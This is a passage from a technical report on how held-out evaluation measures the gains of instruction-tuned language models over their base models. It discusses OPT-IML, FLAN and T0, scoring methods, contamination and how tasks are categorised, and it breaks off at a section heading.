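# Instruction-tuned versus pretrained-only language models: what held-out evaluation can and cannot establish

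## Pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models, and how they are compared

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers pretrain it on a very large body of general text, adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually follows. A *pretrained-only model*, or *base model*, has had no separate stage of instruction tuning after this. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further on examples of many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its answer. Developers usually say that this further training makes a model better at new tasks, and they support the claim by testing the model on material they held out of the tuning. How much such a test proves depends on the material used in both stages of training and on how the testers word the questions and mark the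 answers.

### From next-token prediction to instructions

Pretraining on a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ minimises $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before token $t$. Every token counts equally, and nothing marks one passage as a question and the next as its answer. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of base models that Meta trained this way, the largest with 175 billion parameters. The corpus of books, news, web pages and Reddit threads contained about 180 billion tokens. Meta planned to train on 300 billion tokens, so much of the text was used more than once.

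Instruction tuning keeps the same machinery and changes the data. Each example now has an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?"), an input (the review) and an answer ("positive"). Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, gathered about 2,000 tasks of this kind from eight existing collections and tuned OPT on roughly 1,500 of them. In their usage a *task* is one dataset together with its instruction, and a *task category* is a group of tasks of one kind, such as question answering or summarisation. They call the instruction and input the source, $s_i$, and the answer the target, with tokens $t_{i1}, t_{i2}$ and so on. The loss is

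$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j})$$

The sum includes only answer tokens. The instruction appears to the right of the bar because the model conditions on it, and predicting the instruction badly adds nothing to the loss. Training therefore aims only to make the right answer likely given the instruction and input. In the review example, if "positive" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the example adds about 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

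Computing the loss only on answer tokens is a convention that developers can vary. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) still treats it as the conventional form, although it was never the best weighting of instruction and answer tokens in that study's tests. OPT-IML departs from it slightly, because 5% of its final mix was ordinary pretraining text, which Iyer and colleagues found made tuning more stable. That text has no instruction, so the loss includes every token, as in pretraining.

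The tuning stage is short. Iyer and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps of 256 sequences, each up to 2,048 tokens long, or about 2 billion tokens in total. They put this at 0.6% of OPT's pretraining budget, which fits the 300 billion tokens of the planned run. It would be just over 1% of the 180 billion tokens of distinct text. So brief a stage probably doesn't supply much of what the model knows about language or the world. It could teach the model to treat an instruction as a request for an answer, or just give it practice at particular tasks, and a higher score after tuning doesn't distinguish between the two.

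Commercial assistants often go through further stages, such as training on people's preferences between answers. Instruction tuning, as Iyer and colleagues use the term, does not include those stages; they used existing datasets with known answers.

### One item, prompted two ways

Testers put a task to a model as a *prompt*, the text that the model then continues. Textual entailment makes a convenient example: given a premise, decide whether a second sentence follows from it. Here is an invented item in the form that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used for GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of that year:

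```
All the seats on the morning train were taken, so Marta stood until Leeds.
question: Marta travelled by train. true, false, or neither?
answer:
```

The layout imitates a quiz or a worksheet, of which the web holds plenty, so that the likeliest next word is also the answer. An instruction-tuned model can take the same item as a request, much as one would put it to a person:

```
Premise: All the seats on the morning train were taken, so Marta stood until Leeds.
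Hypothesis: Marta travelled by train.
If the premise is true, is the hypothesis true?
OPTIONS:
- yes
- no
- it is not possible to tell
Answer:
```

Both prompts are *zero-shot*: they contain no solved example. A *few-shot* prompt puts a few solved items ahead of the new one. With a single solved item, to save room, the base model's prompt becomes:

```
The shop stayed shut all day on Tuesday.
question: Customers bought milk inside the shop on Tuesday. true, false, or neither?
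answer: false

All the seats on the morning train were taken, so Marta stood until Leeds.
question: Marta travelled by train. true, false, or neither?
answer:
```

The tuned model's version repeats the whole instruction with each item:

```
Premise: The shop stayed shut all day on Tuesday.
Hypothesis: Customers bought milk inside the shop on Tuesday.
If the premise is true, is the hypothesis true?
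OPTIONS:
- yes
- no
- it is not possible to tell
Answer: no

Premise: All the seats on the morning train were taken, so Marta stood until Leeds.
Hypothesis: Marta travelled by train.
If the premise is true, is the hypothesis true?
OPTIONS:
- yes
- no
- it is not possible to tell
Answer:
```

The solved items are part of the model's prompt and don't change its parameters. They show the model the task and the expected form of the answer. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 of them, while Iyer and colleagues mostly gave five.

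Base models need the worksheet layout because they continue a bare instruction as they would any other text. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from its work with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and FLAN, the instruction-tuned model made from it. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, LaMDA-PT produced "The dog runs after the cat". That failure is weak evidence of how much French the model had learned.

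"Zero-shot" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Brown and colleagues used it to describe only the prompt, and deliberately left open whether the model works out the task afresh or recognises something from its training. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, use it more strictly to mean that the model has seen no examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. Suppose a developer tunes a model on 50,000 entailment items and then tests it on new ones, with no solved examples in the prompt. The test is zero-shot in the first sense but not in the strict one.

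### Turning output into a score

When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, testers mostly use *rank classification*. They compute the probability the model gives to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and take the most probable option as the model's answer. Suppose that after the first prompt above, a base model gives 0.04 to "true", 0.03 to "false" and 0.01 to "neither", and spreads the other 0.92 over other continuations, such as line breaks and names. Rank classification takes "true" as the answer and marks the item correct, even though the model would be unlikely to write "true" if it were generating text freely.

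Options of different lengths are hard to compare because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A four-token option whose tokens each get 0.5 has a probability of about 0.06, below a one-token option at 0.1. To correct for this, Brown and colleagues compared options per token on most datasets. On three datasets, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic cue such as "Answer:", which discounts phrases that are common anywhere. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the tuned model T0, made no correction for length. Two papers can therefore both report rank classification but use different rules to score the same output.

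Wei and colleagues point to another flaw. A model may divide the probability of "yes" among many ways of saying it, so the one wording that the tester checks can end up less probable than "no". To fix this, they include the OPTIONS list in the tuned model's prompt above, which gives the model the wordings it can choose from.

The alternative is to have the model write its own answer. Iyer and colleagues did this for tasks without answer options, taking the most probable token at each step and stopping at an end marker or after 256 tokens. They then compared the output with reference answers using either *exact match*, which gives credit only if the output is the same as a reference, or *Rouge-L*, which gives partial credit. Rouge-L is one of the measures that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for grading automatic summaries by their overlap with human-written ones. It is based on the longest sequence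 of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "Marta travelled by train" and the model writes "Marta went to Leeds by train", the shared sequence is "Marta by train". That covers three of the reference's four words and three of the output's six. F1, the usual way of combining the two fractions, gives 0.6, while exact match gives zero.

Free generation is harder for a model than ranking, because the model has to produce an answer in the expected form and then stop. In the invented case above, the base model puts 0.92 of the probability on other tokens, so it might well begin with a line break and score zero. The choice of prompt and scoring method can favour one model of a pair, but experiments are needed to measure how much it changes the measured gain.

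The two scores also measure different things. An accuracy of 60% means the model got 60 of every 100 items right, whereas a Rouge-L of 60 is a measure of average word overlap. When Iyer and colleagues compared tuning recipes, they averaged the two scores across their validation tasks, most of which they scored by Rouge-L. This average can rank recipes, but a five-point gain does not mean five more correct answers per hundred.

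Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Chance* is the average score from random guessing: 50% with two options, 33.3% with three. The *majority-class* score, or majority baseline, is the score from giving every item the most common label in the dataset. If the answer to 62 of 100 yes/no items is "yes", always answering "yes" scores 62%. A model that scores 60% on that dataset beats chance but not the majority baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence of skill. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT and GPT-3 scored around the majority baseline on two datasets, and suspected that small shifts in probability between the options determined the results.

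Small test sets also add noise. CB, an entailment dataset that recurs in these comparisons, has 56 test examples in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, so each example changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is close to 7 points.

Generated text has no such clear baseline. Random output scores roughly zero on exact match, but a system that does nothing useful can score high on Rouge-L. On a grammar-correction task, for example, a program that copies its input unchanged already shares most of its words with the reference.

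### The claim, and why the pair matters

According to Wei and colleagues, the idea behind FLAN is that a language model taught to perform tasks described by instructions will learn to follow instructions, even for tasks it has not seen. Iyer and colleagues likewise write of improving performance on new tasks "that are never seen during training". This is a stronger claim than that tuned models score higher, because it means the model has acquired something general that carries over to tasks outside the tuning data.

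Comparing any tuned model with any base model would be a poor way to test the effect of instruction tuning, because the two may differ in other ways. Iyer and colleagues had this problem when they compared OPT-IML with tuned models from other groups. They report that OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, Google's PaLM on 800 billion and its T5 on a trillion. T5 also has a different architecture, and some of OpenAI's models had also been trained on human feedback. They concluded that so many differences made the gaps in score hard to explain.

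The better design tests one base model before and after tuning. OPT-IML 175B, for example, starts from the exact parameters of OPT 175B, so the two models share their architecture, size and original pretraining run. Any difference between them comes from the tuning stage. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call their own untuned model "the most direct ablation". An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed.

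Once the models are paired, an evaluator still has to choose the prompts. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the worksheet-style prompts from GPT-3 and gave FLAN instructions, so each model got the kind of text that suited it. Iyer and colleagues used the same prompts for both of their models. I doubt any choice is neutral, because separate prompts let wording differ along with training, and shared prompts can give the base model a format it handles badly.

 

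Even if two models differ only in instruction tuning, comparing them can only attribute a gain to the tuning stage as a whole. The model may have learned to follow instructions, to use the answer words that tests expect, or to do a specific task such as entailment. Developers try to separate these possibilities by holding material out of tuning: new examples from a dataset used in tuning, a new dataset from a task category used in tuning, or an entire task category.

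Material that developers hold out of tuning may still be in the pretraining text, which is too large for anyone to read through. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's pretraining data, but a bug in their filter missed some of it, and retraining would have cost too much. Li and Flanigan distinguish between pretraining data that contains the test itself and pretraining data that contains examples of the task, and the same distinction applies to tuning data.

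*Test-item contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. The model can then answer those items correctly by recalling the answers from training instead of working them out.

*Task contamination* is the presence of examples of the evaluated task in the training data, whether or not they are test items. Evaluating a model trained on such examples is not zero-shot or few-shot in the strict sense, even if every test item is new.

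## Three ways of holding data out, and what each one tests

Some tests are newer to an instruction-tuned model than others. Suppose a developer's tuning data includes film reviews labelled positive or negative, but nothing on textual entailment. The developer can test the model on film reviews left out of tuning, on restaurant reviews from another dataset, or on entailment. All three tests use examples new to the model, but it could do well on the film reviews and fail at entailment, so the scores support different claims.

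### The three settings

Let $E$, $D$ and $C$ be the sets of examples, datasets and task categories in the tuning data. A test example $e$ belongs to a dataset $d$, and through it to a category $c$. Every setting requires $e \notin E$. They differ in what they require of $d$ and $c$:

| Setting | Condition | In the review example | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | $d \in D,\ c \in C$ | New film reviews | The model does well on further examples of this dataset |
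| Cross-dataset | $d \notin D,\ c \in C$ | Restaurant reviews | The model does well on other datasets of a kind it has practised |
| Cross-task | $d \notin D,\ c \notin C$ | Textual entailment | The model does well on kinds of task absent from its tuning |

In the *supervised setting*, the test examples come from the same source as the tuning examples and follow the same labelling rules. A model can score well by learning quirks of the dataset, for instance that film reviewers who mention the running time are usually unhappy. These quirks help much less in the *cross-dataset setting*, but the model has still practised the same kind of task, often with the same answer words. The *cross-task setting* removes that practice too, if the task categories are distinct. It is the only setting that directly tests the claim that tuning teaches a model to follow instructions for new kinds of task.

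$E$, $D$ and $C$ cover only the tuning data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review that classifies tests of generalisation, records the source of the difference between training and test data in each one. This source determines how much control the experimenter has over the data, and so which conclusions the experiment can support. Holding data out gives developers this control over the tuning data, but usually not over the pretraining data.

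Each setting also has its own population, the wider set of cases that a score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions. For an instruction-tuned model, "similar" could mean more examples from one dataset, more datasets from one category, or more categories.

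A simple model of sampling error shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator measures the gain from tuning on $k$ categories, with $m$ datasets in each and $n$ examples in each dataset. Gains vary between categories with standard deviation $\sigma_C$, between datasets within a category with $\sigma_D$, and between examples within a dataset with $\sigma_E$. If the evaluator drew all of them at random, the variance of the average gain would be

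$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{km} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{kmn}$$

The standard error for a claim about new categories includes all three terms. For a claim about new datasets in the same categories, it excludes the category term, and for a claim about new examples from the same datasets, it includes only the example term. In an invented case, the standard deviations are 10 points for categories, 5 for datasets and 50 for examples, and the evaluation uses four categories, two datasets in each and 1,000 examples per dataset. The standard error is then 0.6 points for the supervised claim (new examples), 1.9 for the cross-dataset claim and 5.3 for the cross-task claim (new categories). Ten times as many examples would leave the cross-task figure at 5.3, because only more categories can reduce it much.

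Developers don't choose categories at random either. Iyer and colleagues mostly withheld the ones that earlier papers had withheld, so that they could compare results. They chose their tuning recipe using tasks from only four cross-task categories, two of which, grammar correction and word analogy, contain a single dataset each. Such a set can show that tuning carried over to some new kinds of task, but it is weak evidence of the average gain across new kinds of task.

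### Different uses of "cross-task"

Iyer and colleagues use "cross-task generalization" for both the cross-dataset and the cross-task settings because they count any new dataset as a new task. This report uses "cross-task" only when the whole category is absent from tuning.

Other groups define a task differently. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, a task is a general ability that several datasets test, so a held-out task is what Iyer and colleagues would call a held-out category. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) uses the word more narrowly than either. Its collection, Natural Instructions, splits the work that people did to build nine datasets into 61 tasks, so writing questions for a dataset and answering them are separate tasks. The term is still ambiguous in *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter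 Selection and Update Strength* (2026), which describes a test on "unseen-task" datasets as a benchmark for cross-task generalisation but states that their broad task types can overlap with the training tasks. Its unseen tasks include OCNLI, a Chinese entailment dataset, but its training tasks include another, CMNLI, so testing on OCNLI is a cross-dataset test.

The distinction can change a result a great deal, as an experiment with Natural Instructions shows. The experimenters tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, and varied what they withheld. They also tested GPT-3 without tuning it on any of these tasks, which gives a rough idea of how hard each test was. The scores below are Rouge-L, with full instructions in the prompt:

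| Withheld from tuning | Tuned BART | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| All question-generation tasks | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from QASC, a dataset of science questions | 51 | 22 |
| Only the QASC question-generation task | 56 | 33 |

BART scored 17 on question generation when it had been trained on no question-generation tasks, and 56 on the QASC version when it had been trained on the other twelve. GPT-3 scored 33 on both tests, so they look similar in difficulty, but the comparison is loose because the first test covers a category and the second a single task. The GPT-3 version was also one that OpenAI offered as "davinci-instruct", so it was probably not a pure base model. The 39-point gap still suggests that training on related tasks accounts for much of BART's higher score. A developer who reported only the 56, as performance on an "unseen task", would give a misleading idea of how well the model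 handles a new kind of task.

### How Meta built OPT-IML Bench

Iyer and colleagues used a collection called OPT-IML Bench to tune OPT and test the result in all three settings. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is by far the largest of its eight sources, with about 1,600 tasks. The others include the tasks behind FLAN, a set of 14 datasets whose answers spell out their reasoning, and PromptSource, which supplied the prompts for T0. Because popular datasets appear in several collections, Iyer and colleagues took from three of the smaller ones only what the rest lacked. The final collection has 1,991 tasks, each capped at 100,000 examples, or 30,000 for tasks from FLAN.

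Next they sorted the tasks into more than 100 categories, mostly following the 76 types in Super-NaturalInstructions. Where the collections disagreed, they merged categories by hand, for example "hate speech detection" with "toxic language detection". They merged carefully only for the evaluation tasks. They describe the count of 93 training categories as an estimate from a coarse union of the original labels.

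Some prompts in the FLAN and PromptSource collections reverse a task. For example, a prompt for a question-answering dataset may give the answer and ask for the question. Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN on up to three such prompts per dataset, and T0's developers used them too. Iyer and colleagues removed them because classifying question generation as question answering would blur the categories their settings depend on.

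They then divided the data at three levels:

- They withheld some categories entirely, for cross-task tests.
- They split some of the remaining categories, tuning on part of the datasets and keeping the others for cross-dataset tests.
- For some of the datasets used in tuning, they withheld the original validation and test examples, for supervised tests.

The result was 1,545 training tasks, 35 validation tasks and 87 test tasks. These 1,667 tasks were counted after filtering, and the full collection has another 324 that are in none of the three groups. The split applies only to OPT-IML, since a second version, OPT-IML-Max, was trained on all of the roughly 2,000 tasks, according to Facebook's *opt-iml-max-1.3b* model card.

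Three datasets illustrate the settings. Spider, which requires the model to write an SQL query that answers a question about a database, is supervised because OPT-IML was trained on some Spider examples and tested on others. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, is cross-dataset because the tuning data included other question-answering datasets but not BoolQ. RTE, a textual entailment dataset, is cross-task because Iyer and colleagues withheld the entire entailment category from tuning. A gain on RTE can therefore support the claim about new kinds of task, unlike a gain of any size on Spider.

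Iyer and colleagues used the validation tasks, rather than the test tasks, to choose the tuning recipe, for example how much data to take from each collection. They picked the options with the best average over all three settings. The validation tasks in withheld categories therefore influenced the recipe, even though the model was not tuned on them. COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, is a validation task and also appears in one of the final comparisons with OPT, so that result may be slightly inflated. T0's developers avoided this problem. They chose which saved version of the model to keep based on its scores on held-out examples of the training datasets, without using any held-out tasks.

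### Checking for overlap

Withholding a dataset by name doesn't guarantee that its text is absent from the tuning data. Developers often build several datasets from one source, so the same passage may appear under two names with different instructions. The category split in the Natural Instructions experiment had this weakness, because the model could be tuned to answer questions about some material and then tested on writing questions about the same material.

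Iyer and colleagues adopted a rule from Wang and colleagues that no training task may share a data source with an evaluation task, and applied it in the cross-dataset setting as well. To enforce it, they searched for runs of 13 consecutive tokens, called 13-grams, that occurred in both. For a training task $A$ and an evaluation task $B$, they computed

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } B \text{ that share a 13-gram with some example in } A}{\text{number of examples in } B}$$

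When the overlap was above 1%, a person examined the pair and removed one of the two tasks if they judged that training on $A$ would give an unfair advantage on $B$. With 1,000 evaluation examples, a person would examine only pairs with more than 10 matching examples.

About 14,000 pairs crossed the threshold. The final collection has 1,545 training tasks and 122 evaluation tasks, or about 188,000 pairs, so the readers looked at roughly one pair in 13. People had to judge these pairs because a match can be harmless. Two tasks may quote the same Wikipedia paragraph but require unrelated answers, and Iyer and colleagues kept such pairs. The search also ran on the examples with their prompts filled in, so a long stock phrase shared by two instructions could produce a match on its own.

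This is a fairly careful check for literal copies, but it misses rewordings that break up every run of 13 tokens. It also compares test data only with tuning data, not with OPT's pretraining text. T0's developers did search their model's pretraining corpus for leaks of the held-out tasks.

### Three other designs for the same claim

FLAN, T0 and the model Wang and colleagues trained on Super-NaturalInstructions were all designed for the cross-task setting, but their developers held out data in different ways.

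Wei and colleagues grouped 62 datasets into twelve clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if tuning included nothing from any cluster to which it belongs. To test entailment, they tuned the base model on the other clusters, and to test translation, they started again from the base model and left out translation instead. Testing $c$ clusters therefore takes $c$ separate models. This method allows every cluster to be held out while each model is still tuned on nearly all of the available data. The drawback is that "FLAN" in a table of results refers to a family of models, and no single model produced all the scores.

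T0's developers sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks and withheld four tasks from training: entailment, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. They chose entailment because most people can judge it without being trained to, and sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to entailment. They also left out every dataset on which Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3, to allow a fair comparison. T0 is a single model, so the same parameters are used for all the held-out tasks, as they would be in practice. But the claim that it can do new tasks rests on four tasks that the developers chose in advance, plus 14 from BIG-bench, a separate collection of unusual and difficult problems.

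Wang and colleagues also trained one model for their English tests, Tk-Instruct, but withheld far more. They set aside 12 categories containing 154 tasks, of which 119 are in English, and sampled at most 100 examples from each task. In terms of the variance formula, this favors more categories and datasets over more examples, which suits a claim about new kinds of task. The rule against shared sources noticeably shrank the training set. Setting aside the test tasks left 1,462 others, but the multilingual version of the model was trained on 1,271, because the other 191 came from the same datasets as test tasks.

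Because of these differences, one dataset can fall into different settings in different papers. Iyer and colleagues compare OPT-IML 175B's zero-shot BoolQ score of 80.7% with FLAN's 80.2%. FLAN's score is a cross-task result, since the model was not tuned on any reading comprehension, while OPT-IML's is a cross-dataset result. Tuning also added different amounts to the two scores. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, already scored 81.0% on BoolQ, so FLAN's score, though good, is no evidence that tuning helped.

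### More tuning tasks

If tuning teaches a general skill, practice on more kinds of task should help with tasks the model has never practised. If it mainly teaches the tuned datasets themselves, more tasks should do little for anything else. Iyer and colleagues tested this by tuning OPT 30B on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 randomly chosen tasks, then on the full training set. Each set contained the smaller ones, and the tasks for the supervised tests were always included. The table shows averages of the category scores they report, zero-shot first and five-shot second:

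| Tuning tasks | Cross-task | Cross-dataset | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 / 61 | 15 / 31 | 44 / 49 |
| 64 | 40 / 65 | 21 / 35 | 45 / 50 |
| 256 | 46 / 71 | 27 / 31 | 44 / 50 |
| 1,024 | 53 / 73 | 37 / 44 | 45 / 51 |
| 1,531 | 54 / 71 | 37 / 45 | 44 / 49 |

Only changes within a column are meaningful, because the columns cover different datasets and mix Rouge-L with accuracy. The higher numbers under "cross-task" do not mean that new categories are easier than new datasets.

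As the number of training tasks increased from 16 to 1,024, the zero-shot average rose by 19 points in the cross-task setting and 22 in the cross-dataset setting, while the supervised average barely changed. Adding more tasks of the same kinds did not improve performance on datasets the model was already training on. It did not reduce performance either, although every run had 2,000 steps and so runs with more tasks spent fewer steps on each dataset. A developer who looked only at supervised scores would conclude that the number of tasks hardly matters.

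The cross-task gains are less uniform than the averages suggest. Cause-and-effect classification rose from 21 to 51 between 64 and 256 tasks, while word analogy stayed between 8 and 16. The gains also depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples. In toxic-language detection, one of the cross-dataset categories, going from 16 to 1,024 tasks raised the zero-shot score from 11 to 60, but the five-shot score only from 56 to 65. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the 16-task score almost as much as training on the extra tasks did, so a large part of the zero-shot gain probably came from learning what form the answer should take.

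Some tests in the cross-dataset column also probably started out as cross-task tests and became cross-dataset as the tuning sets grew. The smallest sets had sixteen random tasks, too few to cover all of the more than 90 categories, so they probably contained nothing from the same category as some test datasets. This can't explain the whole rise in scores, because question answering was present from the start and its score on new datasets still rose from 15 to 64.

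Iyer and colleagues then varied the number of categories from the largest 4 to 16, 64 and all 93, with mixed results. The overall zero-shot average rose from 42.2 to 44.7, while the five-shot average fell from 56.9 to 56.0. In the zero-shot cross-task tests, scores rose 20 points on grammar correction and fell 19 on word analogy. Few-shot scores on supervised tasks stayed level or fell slightly. They point out that the first four categories already contain 673 tasks, so even the smallest run was a strong baseline. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about how a model tuned on a handful of tasks from four categories would compare with one tuned on the same number of tasks from 93.

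Other groups found similar gains from more tasks. Wei and colleagues withheld entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering without a passage to consult), then tuned on one to seven of the other task clusters. The average on the withheld clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. T0's developers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55, and the median score rose both times on all five entailment datasets they tested. Wang and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, up to 757. OPT-IML's cross-task zero-shot averages fit that pattern quite well, rising six or seven points with each fourfold increase up to 1,024 tasks.

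More examples of the same tasks did not have this effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance stopped improving at about 64 examples per task. More tasks, however, could make up for a smaller model. T5-large tuned on 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 of a 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 128 tasks. In the Natural Instructions experiments, training on more tasks improved BART's performance on unseen tasks when the prompts included instructions, but brought no tangible benefit when they didn't. This comparison is some of the better evidence that models learn to use the instructions and don't just benefit from more varied practice.

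A similar pattern has appeared in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding answers that a program can check. *RLVE* (2025) compares training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each set again containing the smaller ones. Each environment generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. Performance on held-out environments rose with the number of training environments for every type of model tested. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data can't explain why training on more environments helped. *InternBootcamp* (2025) reports that performance on its own evaluation set rose nearly linearly as the number of training tasks increased from 8 to 512. This is weaker evidence about new tasks unless the evaluation tasks were kept out of training, because larger training sets could otherwise include more of the tasks being tested.

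### Whether small models lose from tuning

One result seems to contradict all this. Wei and colleagues tuned versions of their base model with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on the withheld clusters. Tuning substantially helped the two largest models but made the three smallest worse on these unseen tasks. They suggest that learning the tuning tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions.

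Iyer and colleagues write that their experiments do not show this pattern, since OPT-IML gained more than 20 points zero-shot over OPT at both 30 and 175 billion parameters on the FLAN datasets. But neither size is in the range where Wei and colleagues saw a loss. They tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the result at 30 billion does not contradict any of theirs. The averages also differ in what they cover, because FLAN's size experiment is purely cross-task, while four of the 15 scores in the OPT-IML average, including BoolQ, are cross-dataset.

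Results from smaller models are a better test. T0's developers found gains on held-out tasks at 3 and 11 billion parameters. They suggested that their results might differ from FLAN's because T0 starts from T5, which has a separate encoder for the input and was first trained to fill in missing words, and because T0's prompts are more varied. Wang and colleagues report that Tk-Instruct improved steadily with size across the T5 models, but results from tuned models alone can't show whether tuning helped or hurt at a given size.

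Iyer and colleagues also instruction-tuned OPT at 1.3 billion parameters. On 14 datasets, a mixture of cross-task and cross-dataset tests, the zero-shot average rose from 54.4 to 56.9, while the average with up to 32 solved examples fell from 54.3 to 54.0. On RTE, a cross-task test, zero-shot accuracy rose from 54.2 to 66.8. OPT is decoder-only like LaMDA-PT, without T5's separate encoder, so architecture is unlikely to be the whole reason that FLAN's small models got worse. OPT-IML also had nearly 40 times as many tuning tasks, different prompts and a different base model, and no experiment here separates the effects of these differences. FLAN's result is best read as a finding about one model family tuned on one small set of tasks, and 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold below which instruction tuning fails.

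## How a held-out task can stop being held out

A test can be less new to a model than it looks, even if the developer kept every test item out of the tuning data. The tuning data may include a very similar task under another category name. The developer may add the withheld datasets to the tuning data for a later release of the model. Or the developer may have used scores on withheld tasks to decide how to build the model.

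### Related tasks in different categories

COPA, the dataset of causes and effects, gives a premise and two alternatives and asks which is the more plausible cause or effect. Iyer and colleagues show how four of their source collections phrase it. One of them, CrossFit, provides no written instructions, so the model has to work out the task from the layout. Here is an invented item in each format:

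| Collection | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | (A definition of the task and of the answer format, then:) The car ran out of petrol. (1) The car stopped. (2) The car was repainted. | 1 |
| PromptSource | Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. The car ran out of petrol. so... - The car stopped. - The car was repainted. | The car stopped. |
| FLAN | The car ran out of petrol. What is the effect? OPTIONS: - The car stopped. - The car was repainted. | The car stopped. |
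| CrossFit | The car ran out of petrol. (A) The car stopped. (B) The car was repainted. | The car stopped. |

The same COPA problem can resemble different kinds of task depending on the prompt. The PromptSource version puts "so" after the premise, which makes it a sentence to finish, while the FLAN version is an ordinary multiple-choice question. Developers also classify COPA differently. T0's developers call it sentence completion, Wei and colleagues call it commonsense reasoning, and OPT-IML has a category for cause-and-effect tasks.

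Whether a test is cross-task or cross-dataset depends on how tasks are classified. T0's developers withheld all sentence-completion datasets from tuning, including COPA, so COPA is a cross-task test for T0. T0's median accuracy on it was 90.8%, compared with 55.0% for T5+LM, the untuned model that T0 starts from. But T0's tuning data includes CommonsenseQA, Social IQA and Cosmos QA, which test commonsense knowledge with multiple-choice questions. If the taxonomy had a commonsense category, COPA would belong with them, and the same 36-point gain would be a cross-dataset result.

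*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* groups tasks mostly by form, but acknowledges that grouping by content would be preferable in principle, because most people would call a history exam and a physics exam different tasks whatever the form of the questions. It uses form because datasets labelled "commonsense" range from innate knowledge to graduate-level theorems.

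Two groups disagreed about how to treat paraphrase and entailment tasks. Wei and colleagues leave paraphrase data out of tuning when they test entailment, and vice versa. In a paraphrase task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether they mean the same thing. If they do, each entails the other. A model tuned on paraphrase has therefore practised comparing two sentences and answering yes or no, which is most of the format of an entailment test.

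T0's developers held out entailment but kept three paraphrase datasets in their tuning data, arguing that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them read through two entailment datasets, ANLI and RTE, and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cited Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2020), who found that training on paraphrase before RTE gave worse results than training on entailment alone. These are good reasons to doubt that paraphrase data teaches entailment, but they don't rule out a benefit from practising the form of the test. Models in the earlier experiment got that practice from RTE itself, while T0, which was tuned on no entailment data, could have got it from the paraphrase datasets.

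The same developers were more cautious about sentence completion, because most entailment datasets don't separate strict deduction from plausible inference. Given "The car ran out of petrol", choosing "The car stopped" as the most likely continuation is close to judging that the second sentence follows from the first.

Iyer and colleagues concede that their task categories are subjective. Their example is toxicity detection, which a prompt can present as entailment. The premise is someone's comment, the hypothesis is "This comment is toxic", and the model predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. OPT-IML's tuning data includes toxicity datasets but no entailment category, so rewriting the toxicity prompts this way would train the model on the form of a withheld task without adding a new dataset.

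It is unclear whether WinoGender was fully held out in the OPT-IML paper's evaluation. WinoGender tests whether a pronoun's gender affects how a model interprets a sentence, and the paper used a version that presents it as entailment, which was a withheld category. Accuracy rose from 53.9% for OPT 175B to 72.7% for OPT-IML 175B. The caption describes every task in the results table as held out, but the text notes that WinoGender itself does not come from a withheld category, so other training datasets may have helped.

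### Whether "unseen task" means anything without a taxonomy

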